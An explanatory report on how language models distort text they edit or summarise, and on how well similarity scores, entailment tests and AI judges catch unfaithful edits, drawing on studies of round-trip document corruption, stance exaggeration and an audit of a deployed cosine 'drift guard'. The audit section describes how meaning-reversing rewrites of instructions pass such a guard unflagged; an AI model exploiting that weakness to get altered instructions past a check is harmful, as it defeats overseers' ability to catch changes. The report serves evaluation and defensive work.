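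Here *s* measures how stubborn people are. Suppose *s* is 0.2, everyone starts at 0.5, and the AI system moves every opinion a tenth of the way towards 1. A single edit raises a post to 0.55. People then read the edited posts, adjust their views and write new posts, which the system edits again. Opinions eventually settle at about 0.64, a total shift nearly three times that of one edit. This prediction depends on assumptions about how people influence each other, and the researchers did not observe it in a real network.

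### Many edits to one document

Colleagues may put the same document through a model many times, asking the model to reorganise a spreadsheet, convert the currency or split a file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on such work in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and cookery. The starting documents were real ones from the internet.

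The researchers measured damage by asking a model to make a change and then undo it. In one task, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect editor would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage. Ten of these round trips in a row make 20 edits. The researchers compared each result with the original document, not the previous draft.

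Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each field, because general similarity measures often missed important errors. The program for recipes gives 40 percent of the score to the ingredients, 40 percent to the steps and 20 percent to the tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, but changing 200 grams to 800 grams lowers it. The table shows average scores for some of the models, where 100 means the document came back intact.

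| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost an average of about 25 points, and all 19 models lost an average of about 50. Early results did not always predict later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

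The damage usually came in jumps, though the averages make it look gradual. A model would return a document almost intact several times and then lose ten points or more in a single round trip. These large losses accounted for about 80 percent of all the damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38 percent of its 20-edit runs, and GPT 5.4 in 55 percent. A user who found the first few edits clean could easily conclude that the model was safe to use without further checks.

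Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, whereas the strongest did it mostly by altering content incorrectly. Those errors are probably harder to notice than deletions, since a ledger with a wrong amount looks as complete as a correct one.

Scores fell further on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Scores also fell with more edits, though at a decreasing rate. If every round trip had done as much proportional damage as the first, GPT 5.4 would have ended the main test at about 56 instead of 71.5. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, its score fell to 58.7 and showed no sign of levelling off.

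Four GPT models did slightly worse when they were given basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code than when they had to write out the whole document again. GPT 5.4's score, for example, fell from 71.5 to 68.3. Making small changes with tools might seem safer, but the models often used the tools to write out whole files anyway. A better-designed system might give a different result.

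Some results in the same data are encouraging. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models returned the files essentially undamaged after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the researchers' standard of at least 98 points in 11 of the 52 fields. Models also handled local changes, such as altering text in place, better than splitting, merging or sorting a whole document. The score rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, a model only 16 months newer. The strongest models in the test date from early 2026 or before, so its scores may understate what newer models can do.

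These tasks are much harder than proofreading, but they are still a fair test of editing because each request calls for a new arrangement or format and does not permit changes to the facts. Each program weighs errors differently, so a loss of 25 points does not mean that a quarter of the sentences are false. A low score also cannot show whether the model made its mistake while making the edit or while reversing it. The method leaves out changes with no exact opposite, such as a request to improve the style, so it cannot detect when polishing changes "may lower" to "lowers".

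### Writing from a stated position

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also reports a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 55 of them to a group that could use gpt-4o-mini for help and 45 to write unaided, then used another model to classify each essay as for, against or neutral. Among people who had the chatbot write much of their essay, the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher than among those who wrote unaided. These heavy users also felt that the essay was less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with it.

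The trial randomized only access to the chatbot, and participants decided how much to use it. People with no firm opinion may have relied on it more, and their essays would have been more neutral anyway. People who used it only for information or advice wrote essays that resembled the unaided ones. The trial therefore provides little evidence that a model changes an author's position when it edits a finished draft.

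In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested whether a position stays the same when one person uses a model to write an argument and another uses a model to read it. They gave a model one of five positions on each of 112 debating propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax": agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. The model wrote a short argument from that position. A second session of the same model, which saw only the proposition and the argument, then chose which of the five positions the argument expressed.

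For each proposition, the researchers put the results in a five-by-five table. The rows are the positions the model started from, the columns are the positions it read back, and each cell gives the probability that the row's position was read back as the column's. If every position survived, the diagonal would contain only ones. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal over all the propositions. Random guessing would give 0.2.

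With the standard prompts, GPT-4.1 scored highest of the nine models at 0.686, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.593. About four-fifths of GPT-5.4's errors were exaggerations, in which it turned a moderate position into its strong version. It recovered the two strong positions more than 98 percent of the time, but plain "agree" and "disagree" only about 14 percent of the time. It reversed a position in only about 2 percent of all outcomes.

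The researchers then asked GPT-5.4 to check its own work at both stages, which raised the score to 0.613. Asking it to check as an impartial reviewer would raised the score to 0.637, and allowing more reasoning raised it to 0.775. Exaggeration fell from 0.328 of all outcomes to 0.119 but was still the most common error. With the extra reasoning, however, the survival rate of neutral positions fell from 0.721 to 0.607.

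This test measures writing and reading rather than editing. The model starts from a label such as "agree" and has to invent the reasons, so it has no source text to preserve. Someone who asks for an argument in favour of a fuel tax may also expect a forceful one, whether they agree with the tax mildly or strongly. A low score can also result from the second session misreading a faithful argument.

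To separate writing errors from reading errors, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether society should abandon the use of AI. When the model was told to agree that it should, most readers took all 20 arguments as disagreeing, so the writing was at fault. When it was told to disagree, the readers saw ordinary disagreement, but GPT-5.4 consistently read the same arguments as strong disagreement. The study was small, with one proposition and nine readers. But the model's reading errors may matter for editing, because a model that mistakes a moderate claim for a strong one could strengthen it in a rewrite without detecting the change.

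## Can a text-similarity score find the line?

A text-similarity score is a single number that measures how alike two texts are. A developer could score each edit against its source text and approve the edit if the score is above a fixed cutoff. This check could run on millions of edits and would always give the same result for the same pair of texts. But it can work only if faithful edits usually score higher than unfaithful ones. Often they do not, because the scores depend mostly on wording, and changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

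### Counting changed words

The simplest score is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Changing "stoped" to "stopped" takes one insertion, as does changing "40" to "400". A program can count whole words instead of characters.

Word overlap, also called the Jaccard index, ignores word order and repetition:

> word overlap = distinct words found in both texts ÷ distinct words found in either text

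The result is 1 if the two texts use exactly the same words and 0 if they share none. The drug-trial sentence has 22 distinct words. Version 6 replaces "lower" with "raise" and leaves everything else alone, including the misspelling, so the two texts share 21 of their 23 distinct words, an overlap of 0.91. The faithful version 2 shares 18 of 28, or 0.64. The table gives both measures for the first six versions, assuming each makes only the change described.

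| Version | Change | Edit distance in words | Word overlap | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spelling corrected | 1 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 2 | Reworded | 6 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 3 | "suggest" becomes "show" and "may lower" becomes "lowers" | 3 | 0.79 | No |
| 4 | Chest pain left out | 12 | 0.55 | No |
| 5 | 40 becomes 400 | 1 | 0.91 | No |
| 6 | "lower" becomes "raise" | 1 | 0.91 | No |

Versions 1, 5 and 6 score the same on both measures, so no cutoff can separate the spelling correction from the other two. A cutoff low enough to pass version 2 would also pass the overstated benefit in version 3. A cutoff of 0.6 would flag the omission in version 4, but only because the text is so short. In a report with 1,000 distinct words, deleting the same clause would remove at most ten of them, and the overlap would still be at least 0.99.

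Researchers often use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to assess a score without choosing a cutoff. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful edit scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means every faithful edit scores higher than every unfaithful one, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is fully reversed. The table's two faithful versions and four unfaithful ones make eight pairs. By word overlap, the faithful version scores higher in three pairs, lower in three and the same in two, so the AUROC is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5.

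BLEU, introduced in 2002, became the most widely used score in machine translation. It takes some account of word order by measuring how many of the runs of one to four words in a new text also appear in a reference text. It then averages the results and penalises very short texts. Counting longer runs gives a worse result for the drug-trial sentence. The source contains 17 of the 21 four-word runs in the reversed version 6 (81 percent), but only 8 of the 22 in the faithful version 2 (36 percent).

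### Comparing embeddings

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give a simple example of what counting words gets wrong. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". Embeddings are meant to avoid this, because a model that has learned from large amounts of text can give similar numbers to "foreign" and "imported". The usual way to compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

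> cosine similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and the denominator is 5 × 5 = 25, so the cosine similarity is 0.96. Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

A single embedding for a whole text can blur its details. BERTScore therefore gives each word its own embedding, which also depends on the rest of the sentence. It then looks for each word's best match, meaning the highest cosine similarity with any word in the other text. With the source text as the reference, the formulas are:

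> recall = average best match for the words of the source
>
> precision = average best match for the words of the edit
>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Keeping recall and precision separate could help in checking edits. An omission such as version 4 should lower recall, since the words about chest pain have no good match in the edit, and an invention such as version 7 should lower precision. But because the scores are averaged over words, a single word that reverses the meaning has little effect. Even if "raise" in version 6 matched nothing in the source and every other word matched perfectly, precision would be 23 ÷ 24, or 0.96.

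Zhang and colleagues tested several scores on pairs of questions, only some of which were paraphrases. On ordinary pairs from the website Quora, BLEU had an AUROC of 0.707 and BERTScore's F1 had 0.761. On pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", BLEU fell to 0.527, close to guessing. BERTScore fell to 0.685, which means it still ranked a false paraphrase above a true one in nearly a third of comparisons.

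Negation causes similar trouble for embeddings of whole sentences. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with the headline's negation. Human raters had given the paraphrase a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. One model gave the paraphrase 0.88 and the negation 0.96.

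The example is a slightly unfair test, since a study is not the same as DNA. But Cao found the same weakness in a larger collection of sentence pairs. For pairs that human raters scored between 0.8 and 1, the models on average placed the negation closer than the paraphrase about 23 percent of the time. For pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, they did so about half the time.

Cao traces this partly to how researchers define similarity. Human raters judge it largely by whether two texts share a topic and details, and a sentence and its negation share nearly all of both. This definition is useful in a search engine, where someone looking for evidence that a drug works probably also wants evidence that it doesn't.

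Similarity scores are also easy to misread. A cosine similarity of 0.9 does not mean two texts share 90 percent of their meaning. One family of models in Cao's study gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs people had rated as very dissimilar, so a cutoff that is strict for one model may let through almost anything scored by another. Zhang and colleagues offer a version of BERTScore rescaled so that randomly paired sentences average zero. This makes the scores easier to read but does not change how edits rank.

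In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well text-similarity scores agree with human judgement and concluded that agreement depends on the task and the data. For example, ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a summary shares with a reference, was the weakest ROUGE variant in one study and the best in another. A good result on translation or search is therefore weak evidence that a score can check edits.

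### A check that approved everything

Developers still use cosine cutoffs in working software. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited several examples, including a "drift guard" in a deployed AI system. Much like a check on an edit, the guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60.

Frias gave the guard 56 rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction and 15 that kept it. The guard flagged none of them. The rewrites that changed the meaning scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, far above the cutoff, and those that kept it scored between 0.869 and 0.993. One instruction began, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". A rewrite that changed "Withhold" to "Administer" scored 0.9608.

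A higher cutoff would hardly have helped, because the two ranges overlap almost completely. Frias measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful edits that a checker approves and the share of unfaithful edits that it rejects. A checker that approves everything scores 0.5. Even with the cutoff chosen to suit the test data, the guard scored no higher than 0.58.

The results also varied with the type of change. The table shows the AUROC for four types in two sets of tests. The first set came from the developers' project, and the second came from a separate session that had seen neither the first set nor the code.

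| Change to the instruction | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" becomes "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the first set, every weakened instruction scored higher than every faithful rewrite. For negation, which has had most of the attention in embedding research, the results were closer to guessing than to a reversed ranking. Results were worst for the types of change in versions 3 and 5 of the drug-trial sentence, which alter the strength of a claim or change a number. An editor working quickly could easily make either change.

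Other tools had similar problems. LlamaIndex, a software library for building AI applications, includes a tool that accepts an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8. In Frias's tests, it accepted between 42.5 and 85 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. LangChain, another library, has a filter that removes documents as duplicates when their similarity reaches 0.95. In 20 to 90 percent of cases, it discarded a document that contradicted the original. Frias also read four sets of tests that developers had written for such tools. None contained a pair of texts with nearly the same wording but opposite meanings, so the tests could not have revealed the fault.

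Frias then tested five cutoffs already in use, from 0.30 to 0.95, with nine embedding model configurations on two tasks. Balanced accuracy across the 90 combinations ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

### Separating wording from meaning

These failures could mean that embeddings contain no information about whether an edit reverses the meaning, or that they contain it but differences in wording obscure it. Ordinary examples cannot show which explanation is right, because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two and restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's examples, a typical reversal had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a full restatement about 0.06.

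Frias therefore built a two-by-two test with four variants of each original sentence. The examples below use a shortened form of the drug-trial sentence, "The drug may lower relapse rates."

| | Most words kept | Most words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | The drug might lower relapse rates. | Patients taking it could have fewer recurrences. |
| Opposite meaning | The drug may raise relapse rates. | Patients taking it could have more recurrences. |

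Comparing the top and bottom rows within a column shows whether a score depends on meaning, since the amount of rewording is about the same. Comparing the columns within a row shows whether the score depends on wording. Frias wrote ten originals for each of two tasks, which made 80 pairs of texts. The tasks were to tell whether two hypotheses were distinct and whether a constraint had survived a rewrite.

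All nine configurations detected differences in wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.975 and 1.000. Their AUROCs for detecting differences in meaning ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The deployed guard's configuration scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, about the same as guessing. The two strongest models did much better, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90 when both the reversals and the paraphrases kept most of the original words, so their embeddings did contain information about reversals.

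Comparing only the bottom-left cell with the top-right one, the comparison that ordinary examples tend to provide, would have hidden this. When Frias ran that test, the AUROC was exactly zero in 13 of 18 combinations of configuration and task and never above 0.040. Someone who ran only that test would conclude that embeddings get meaning backwards. Part of the fault therefore lies in how people have tested embeddings, and some claims that embeddings cannot represent negation may rest on the same mistake. Frias twice drew a false conclusion from such comparisons during the study and withdrew both after a review.

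But the edits a checker receives in use often resemble those in the careless test. A one-word change that reverses the meaning may be followed by a thorough paraphrase. The best cutoff for lightly reworded texts differed from the best cutoff for heavily reworded ones by 0.11 to 0.56 (median 0.264), so any single cutoff will be wrong for one group or the other.

Frias tried three repairs on the two sets of guard tests:

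| Repair | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| A better embedding model | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine similarity combined with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| A model trained to detect entailment | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The first two rows give balanced accuracy and the third gives AUROC. Guessing would score 0.5 on each. Combining the cosine with word overlap looked promising, and Frias predicted before the test that it would work. It failed on the second set because the second set's author reworded the faithful examples differently. Their word overlap with the originals ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so a correction based on the first author's habits did not work for the second author. The entailment model also fell to near chance, although this was a small test of one model.

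The audit is small. Each cell of the two-by-two test has only ten pairs, so the highest figure, 0.900, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons at high word overlap were clearly better than chance. One AI model generated the examples in a single style of short instructions, one person labelled them, and Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The 0 out of 56 result is strong evidence against that system's guard, but other checkers could have quite different failure rates.

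### Larger tests with controlled edits

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 embedding models on more than 13,000 examples. The paper's software turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, makes one change to the graph and generates a new sentence. It can turn "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". A model fails an example if it scores the altered sentence at least as close to the original as a paraphrase.

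| Change | How often it fooled the models |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its opposite | 31% |
| Negation | 29% |
| Roles swapped | 21% |
| A detail removed | 10% |
| A word replaced by a broader term ("snake" becomes "animal") | 9% |

The low figures for the last two types are less reassuring than they look, because Li and colleagues kept only altered sentences that an entailment model classified with high confidence as contradicting the original. Deleting a detail or using a broader term often doesn't contradict the original, so the filter would have removed many of the subtler cases, such as omitting the chest pain.

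The results also support Frias's explanation. Li and colleagues used two collections of paraphrases, one that kept nearly all the original words and one that kept far fewer. The model LaBSE had the best overall score on the first collection, at 0.966, but scored only 0.544 on the second. The altered sentences came from the same process both times, so the two tests differed in the wording of the honest paraphrases that LaBSE had to recognise.

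Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, controlled the size of the change more strictly. They inserted either "not" or a harmless "a" or "the" (or the Dutch equivalents) into a sentence, so that both versions gained exactly one word. On short descriptions of skills, one Dutch model separated the two kinds of insertion almost completely, placing the sentences with "not" farther from the originals than those with an added article. FastText, an older model, placed the sentences with "not" closer. The researchers inserted the words at random positions, so many test sentences were ungrammatical, but the contrast between the models matches the wide spread Frias found.

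For translation, the relevant test is whether a model can tell which of two English sentences matches a sentence in another language. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) ran this test in more than 275 languages, with one English sentence correct and the other altered. LaBSE chose correctly 88 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and beat an embedding model more than ten times its size. Negation was the easiest change to detect, whereas it was among the hardest in Li and colleagues' study. This may be partly because both English sentences differ completely in wording from a sentence in, for example, Romansh, so the altered one gains no advantage from repeating the original words.

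In two of the collections, average accuracy fell by 15 to 16 percent between single sentences and paragraphs in which only one sentence had changed. An editor usually works on whole paragraphs or documents, where one false sentence is a small share of the text. The small distances by which grammar edits moved the student essays are therefore weak evidence that the edits were faithful, since reversing a comparison could move an essay just as little.

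### Training embeddings to notice small changes

Cao tried to improve existing embeddings without retraining the models. Cosine similarity multiplies two lists of numbers position by position and adds the products, so Cao could measure how much each position helps rank a paraphrase above a negation. Cao then gave more weight to the positions that helped most. The new scores ranked the paraphrase higher 81.9 percent of the time, up from 77.3, but their agreement with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. On a harder test that combined negations with opposites, learning the weights from 200 examples raised accuracy from 59 to 74 percent.

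The cost was low, but the method improves detection only of the distinctions in its training examples. Weights that detect "not" may still miss the difference between "must" and "should", which was harder for the guard in Frias's audit to detect.

Changing the models themselves can have much greater drawbacks. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) retrained four embedding models, adding sentences that looked almost the same as the originals but meant something else. On a standard measure of search quality, three of the models did 8 to 9 percent worse than versions trained without these sentences, and the fourth did 40 percent worse. The models became better at telling apart sentences that differed by a negation or a reversed spatial relation, but the improvement was less clear for pairs such as "the dog bit the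 man" and "the man bit the dog".

Ralev and colleagues suggest a geometric reason for the conflict. Search requires texts on the same topic to have similar embeddings, which pushes a sentence's embedding towards the sum of its parts. A sum is the same in any order, so it can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". LaBSE's results in the translation test are hard to reconcile with this account, because its developers had also trained it on near misses and it was still one of the best models there. But that test did not measure search, where the losses occurred.

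Keeping a separate embedding for each word does not solve the problem by itself. Ralev and colleagues tested a method called MaxSim, which takes each word's best match in the other text, much as BERTScore does. It improved search results but gave near-perfect scores to sentences with altered meanings. A small model that used the whole grid of word similarities did better, because it could learn which patterns of matches signal a reversal. The resulting system uses the embeddings to find related texts and a second model to judge meaning.

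### Using a score to choose what to check

Some commercial systems already divide the work in this way. A semantic cache saves money by reusing a chatbot's earlier answer when somebody asks a similar question. It can reuse the wrong answer, because questions like "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription" are very similar but need different answers. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) found in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* that a loose fixed cutoff led to wrong answers on 11 to 34 percent of requests in two large datasets. Those figures are probably too high, because a human check found errors in the labels for very similar questions.

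Xin and Abouelseoud replaced the single cutoff with two. The cache reuses an answer without further checks if the similarity is at least 0.97 and rejects it below a lower limit. A second model decides the cases in between. The benefit depended heavily on that model. A ready-made one helped slightly on one dataset but made results worse on the other, where it ranked the doubtful cases less accurately than the similarity score had. Training it on examples from each dataset raised its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.88 on one and from 0.60 to 0.71 on the other. But on several years of customer-support messages, the same kind of training made results worse because the share of correct matches changed over time.

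An editing checker could use the middle zone, but automatic approval at the top would be dangerous. Two questions with a similarity of 0.97 are often the same question, but an edit usually starts from a copy of the source, so nearly all edits to a long document will score that high, including harmful ones. In Frias's audit, some rewrites that broke the source's meaning scored above 0.99.

Moving the upper cutoff would not solve the problem. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports, citing earlier work on caches, that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily and that the best cutoff varies widely from one stored question to another. For edits, the best cutoff also depends on the length of the text and how much rewording the user asked for. A cutoff strict enough to catch "raise" in a proofread sentence would reject almost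 every good paraphrase.

A score is more useful for finding passages to check. A program can match each sentence of the edit with the most similar sentence in the source, then list every pair that differs, along with any sentence in either text that has no good match. Unmatched sentences may be omissions or inventions, so a person or a second model can examine them first. If the user asked only for spelling corrections, a word-by-word comparison can list every change that goes beyond them. Every changed sentence should still be checked, even if its score is high. Only sentences the model left unchanged can skip the check, and even they may read differently if the text around them has changed.

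## Do entailment tests and AI judges find it better?

One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first must also accept the second. Entailment depends on what the texts claim, not how many words they share, so in principle it is better for checking edits than a similarity score. Researchers test for it with specially trained models or with AI judges, which are language models asked to grade or compare texts. Both can find changes that similarity scores miss, but many of their errors involve the kinds of text that editing produces, such as near copies with one wrong detail and accurate simplifications in new words.

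### Testing in both directions

An edit passes the full test if the source text entails the edit, meaning the editor added nothing, and the edit entails the source, meaning the editor lost nothing. The table applies this test to the drug-trial sentence.

| Version | Change | Source entails edit (nothing added)? | Edit entails source (nothing lost)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reworded | Yes | Yes |
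| 3 | "may lower" becomes "lowers" | No | Yes |
| 4 | Chest pain left out | Yes | No |
| 5 | 40 becomes 400 | No | No |
| 6 | "lower" becomes "raise" | No | No |
| 7 | Endorsement invented | No | Yes |

Only version 2 passes, although it shares fewer words with the source than versions 3, 5 and 6 do. The first direction amounts to Kaliutau's check for situations that the source allows but the edit rules out. The second direction detects the omission in version 4, which Kaliutau's check missed.

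Version 3 passes in the second direction because anyone who accepts that the drug lowers relapse rates must also accept that it may. But in ordinary use "may" also signals doubt, which version 3 leaves out. Versions 3 and 7 fail in the same direction, so the test can flag both, but its result doesn't show which claim is exaggerated and which is invented.

### Which losses matter

A summary always fails the second direction because nobody can recover the full text from it. Suppose one summary of the drug-trial sentence leaves out the size of the trial and another leaves out the chest pain. Both pass the first direction and fail the second. Because the test treats them alike, somebody has to specify which facts a summary must keep.

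Penalising every lost fact does not solve the problem. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes an embedding model trained to give high similarity scores to texts that keep nearly all the facts in their source. The researchers tested it on 1,600 news summaries that experts had rated for factual consistency. The training reduced the correlation between the model's scores and the experts' ratings from a weak 0.21 to 0.02, where 1 would be perfect and 0 means no relation. After the training, a faithful summary could score badly simply because summaries leave out facts.

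A more selective approach is to choose a fact and test whether the summary depends on it. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) replace the chosen fact in the source with others of the same type and measure the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary each time. If "chest pain" in the source became "nausea" or "headaches", a summary that mentions chest pain should become much less probable, while the probability of one that omits it should hardly change. They tested the method on 80 matched pairs of summaries, one covering the fact and one omitting it. They call it a useful extra signal, but the result still varies with the summary's wording, and a person or another program has to choose the fact.

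### Scoring sentences and asking questions

SummaC, a method from 2022, applies an entailment model to whole documents. The model scores every pairing of a source sentence with an output sentence. A small network then combines each output sentence's scores into one, and the program averages these (Cripwell, Legrand and Gardent, 2024, *Evaluating Document Simplification*). This checks only for additions, so Cripwell and colleagues also ran it in reverse, with one score for each source sentence, to check for losses.

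The method should catch an invented sentence, since nothing in the source supports it. But, as with BERTScore, averaging can hide a serious error. If 19 sentences score 1 and one whose meaning was reversed scores 0, the average is still 0.95. Using the lowest score instead would fix this, but then one false alarm would fail the whole text.

Evidence for a sentence may also be spread over several source sentences. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, ran six checkers on summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers. One of them, AlignScore, gave the legal summaries an average of 0.36 when given only the closest matching source sentences, and 0.64 when also given two sentences on either side of each match. An editor who merges or splits sentences could lower scores in a similar way.

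QAFactEval, another method from 2022, picks out possible answers in the edited text, such as names and phrases, and writes a question for each. A second model answers the questions from the source. The program then scores how well each pair of answers matches and averages the scores, leaving out unsuitable questions. For version 5, "How many patients were in the trial?" would get 400 from the edit and 40 from the source. For version 4, every question drawn from the edit would get a matching answer, so the checker also has to draw questions from the source, such as "Why did two patients stop treatment?"

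Questions like these work well for checking names, numbers and reasons. They work less well for version 3, because "What does the drug lower?" has the same answer in both texts. Cripwell and colleagues add that a very short output may yield only a few easy questions, and that a simplified text will score poorly if the program fails to match different phrases that mean the same thing.

### Checking claim by claim

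A checker can also split a text into single claims and look for support for each. The drug-trial sentence contains roughly four:

- Early results suggest that the drug may lower relapse rates in some adults.
- The trial had 40 patients.
- Two of them stopped treatment.
- They stopped because of chest pain.

For version 5, the checker would report that the source doesn't support the stated size of the trial, which is more useful to an editor than a score of 0.75. To catch version 4, it must also split the source into claims and look for each one in the edit.

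However, splitting can introduce errors. If the program shortens the first claim in version 3 to "The drug may lower relapse rates", it will find support in the source and miss the exaggeration. People do not split texts consistently either. In *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím, 2025), pairs of annotators extracted claims from comments on news articles. The comments contained about three claims on average, and the two annotators' counts differed by about two. The annotators also had to decide which claims were worth checking, which probably explains part of this gap.

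The result also depends on whether the checker uses outside sources. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used four methods that check each claim using outside sources, and found that human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than model summaries. Some earlier studies had found the opposite. The paper's explanation is that people more often add true background on purpose, while models more often add fabrications, and a check against the source alone penalises both. Penalising both is usually right when someone asked only for an edit, because they did not request even true additions.

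### Giving a judge written instructions

An AI judge can consider a whole text at once and follow a rubric, a written set of grading rules. One rubric reproduced in *AutoMetrics* (2025) combines simplicity, fluency and meaning into a single score from 0 to 100 for a simplified sentence. A clumsy but faithful sentence could therefore get the same middling score as a smooth one that has dropped a warning.

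Asking separate questions should help, but judges do not always answer them independently. *DETECT* (2025) compared an AI judge with human graders on simplified German texts. People's scores for simplicity and preserved meaning were only weakly correlated (0.25), while the judge's were strongly correlated (0.82), as though a good general impression had raised both. The judge also gave total scores between 40 and 100 to a group of texts that people had scored below 20.

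A rubric that names specific errors leaves the judge less room for general impressions. The rubric in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) lists errors such as wrong names or numbers and facts that can't be confirmed from the source. The judge must also cite numbered sentences from the source, so a person can look up the evidence for a verdict. Kaliutau's checklist worked in a similar way.

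The instructions must also specify whether the judge is checking support or truth. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions as factually correct or not. Judges told to look for support in a short reference answer often rejected true answers that contained an extra detail. Asking about factual correctness instead brought the verdicts closer to the human labels for most combinations of judge and answering model.

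A checker of edits needs the opposite instruction. Suppose the author wrote that the trial had 40 patients when it had 60. A judge that checks whether the edited text is true might approve a silent change to 60, although the source does not support it.

### Agreement with human labels

The strongest judges agree with people most of the time when checking facts. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on understanding long documents, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched human labels of factual consistency about 91 percent of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.77 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect. The human labels are imperfect, as a later section explains.

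A checker with a 9 percent error rate can still be tiresome to use. If ten of 1,000 edits change the meaning, a judge that is right 91 percent of the time on both harmful and harmless edits would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 89 of the 990 harmless ones. Roughly nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

Some of the apparent errors are faults in the benchmarks. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested 13 checkers on 1,749 examples from 14 collections and found that 6.7 percent of the examples had wrong labels and 9.1 percent were ambiguous. They corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. They measured performance with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the scores for the two labels.

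| Checker | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| MiniCheck 7B, trained for this task | 73.4 | 81.2 |

The improvement is probably somewhat overstated. People reviewed an example only if a model had disagreed with its label and three AI judges had approved the model's reasoning, so any mistake shared by the models and the original annotators stayed in the data. The ambiguous cases were often real problems of interpretation. In one type, the document gives a figure such as 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000, in a context that does not seem to require an exact number. Adding nine worked examples to the instructions improved the results of 11 of the 12 general-purpose models, which suggests that the task is hard to define in words alone.

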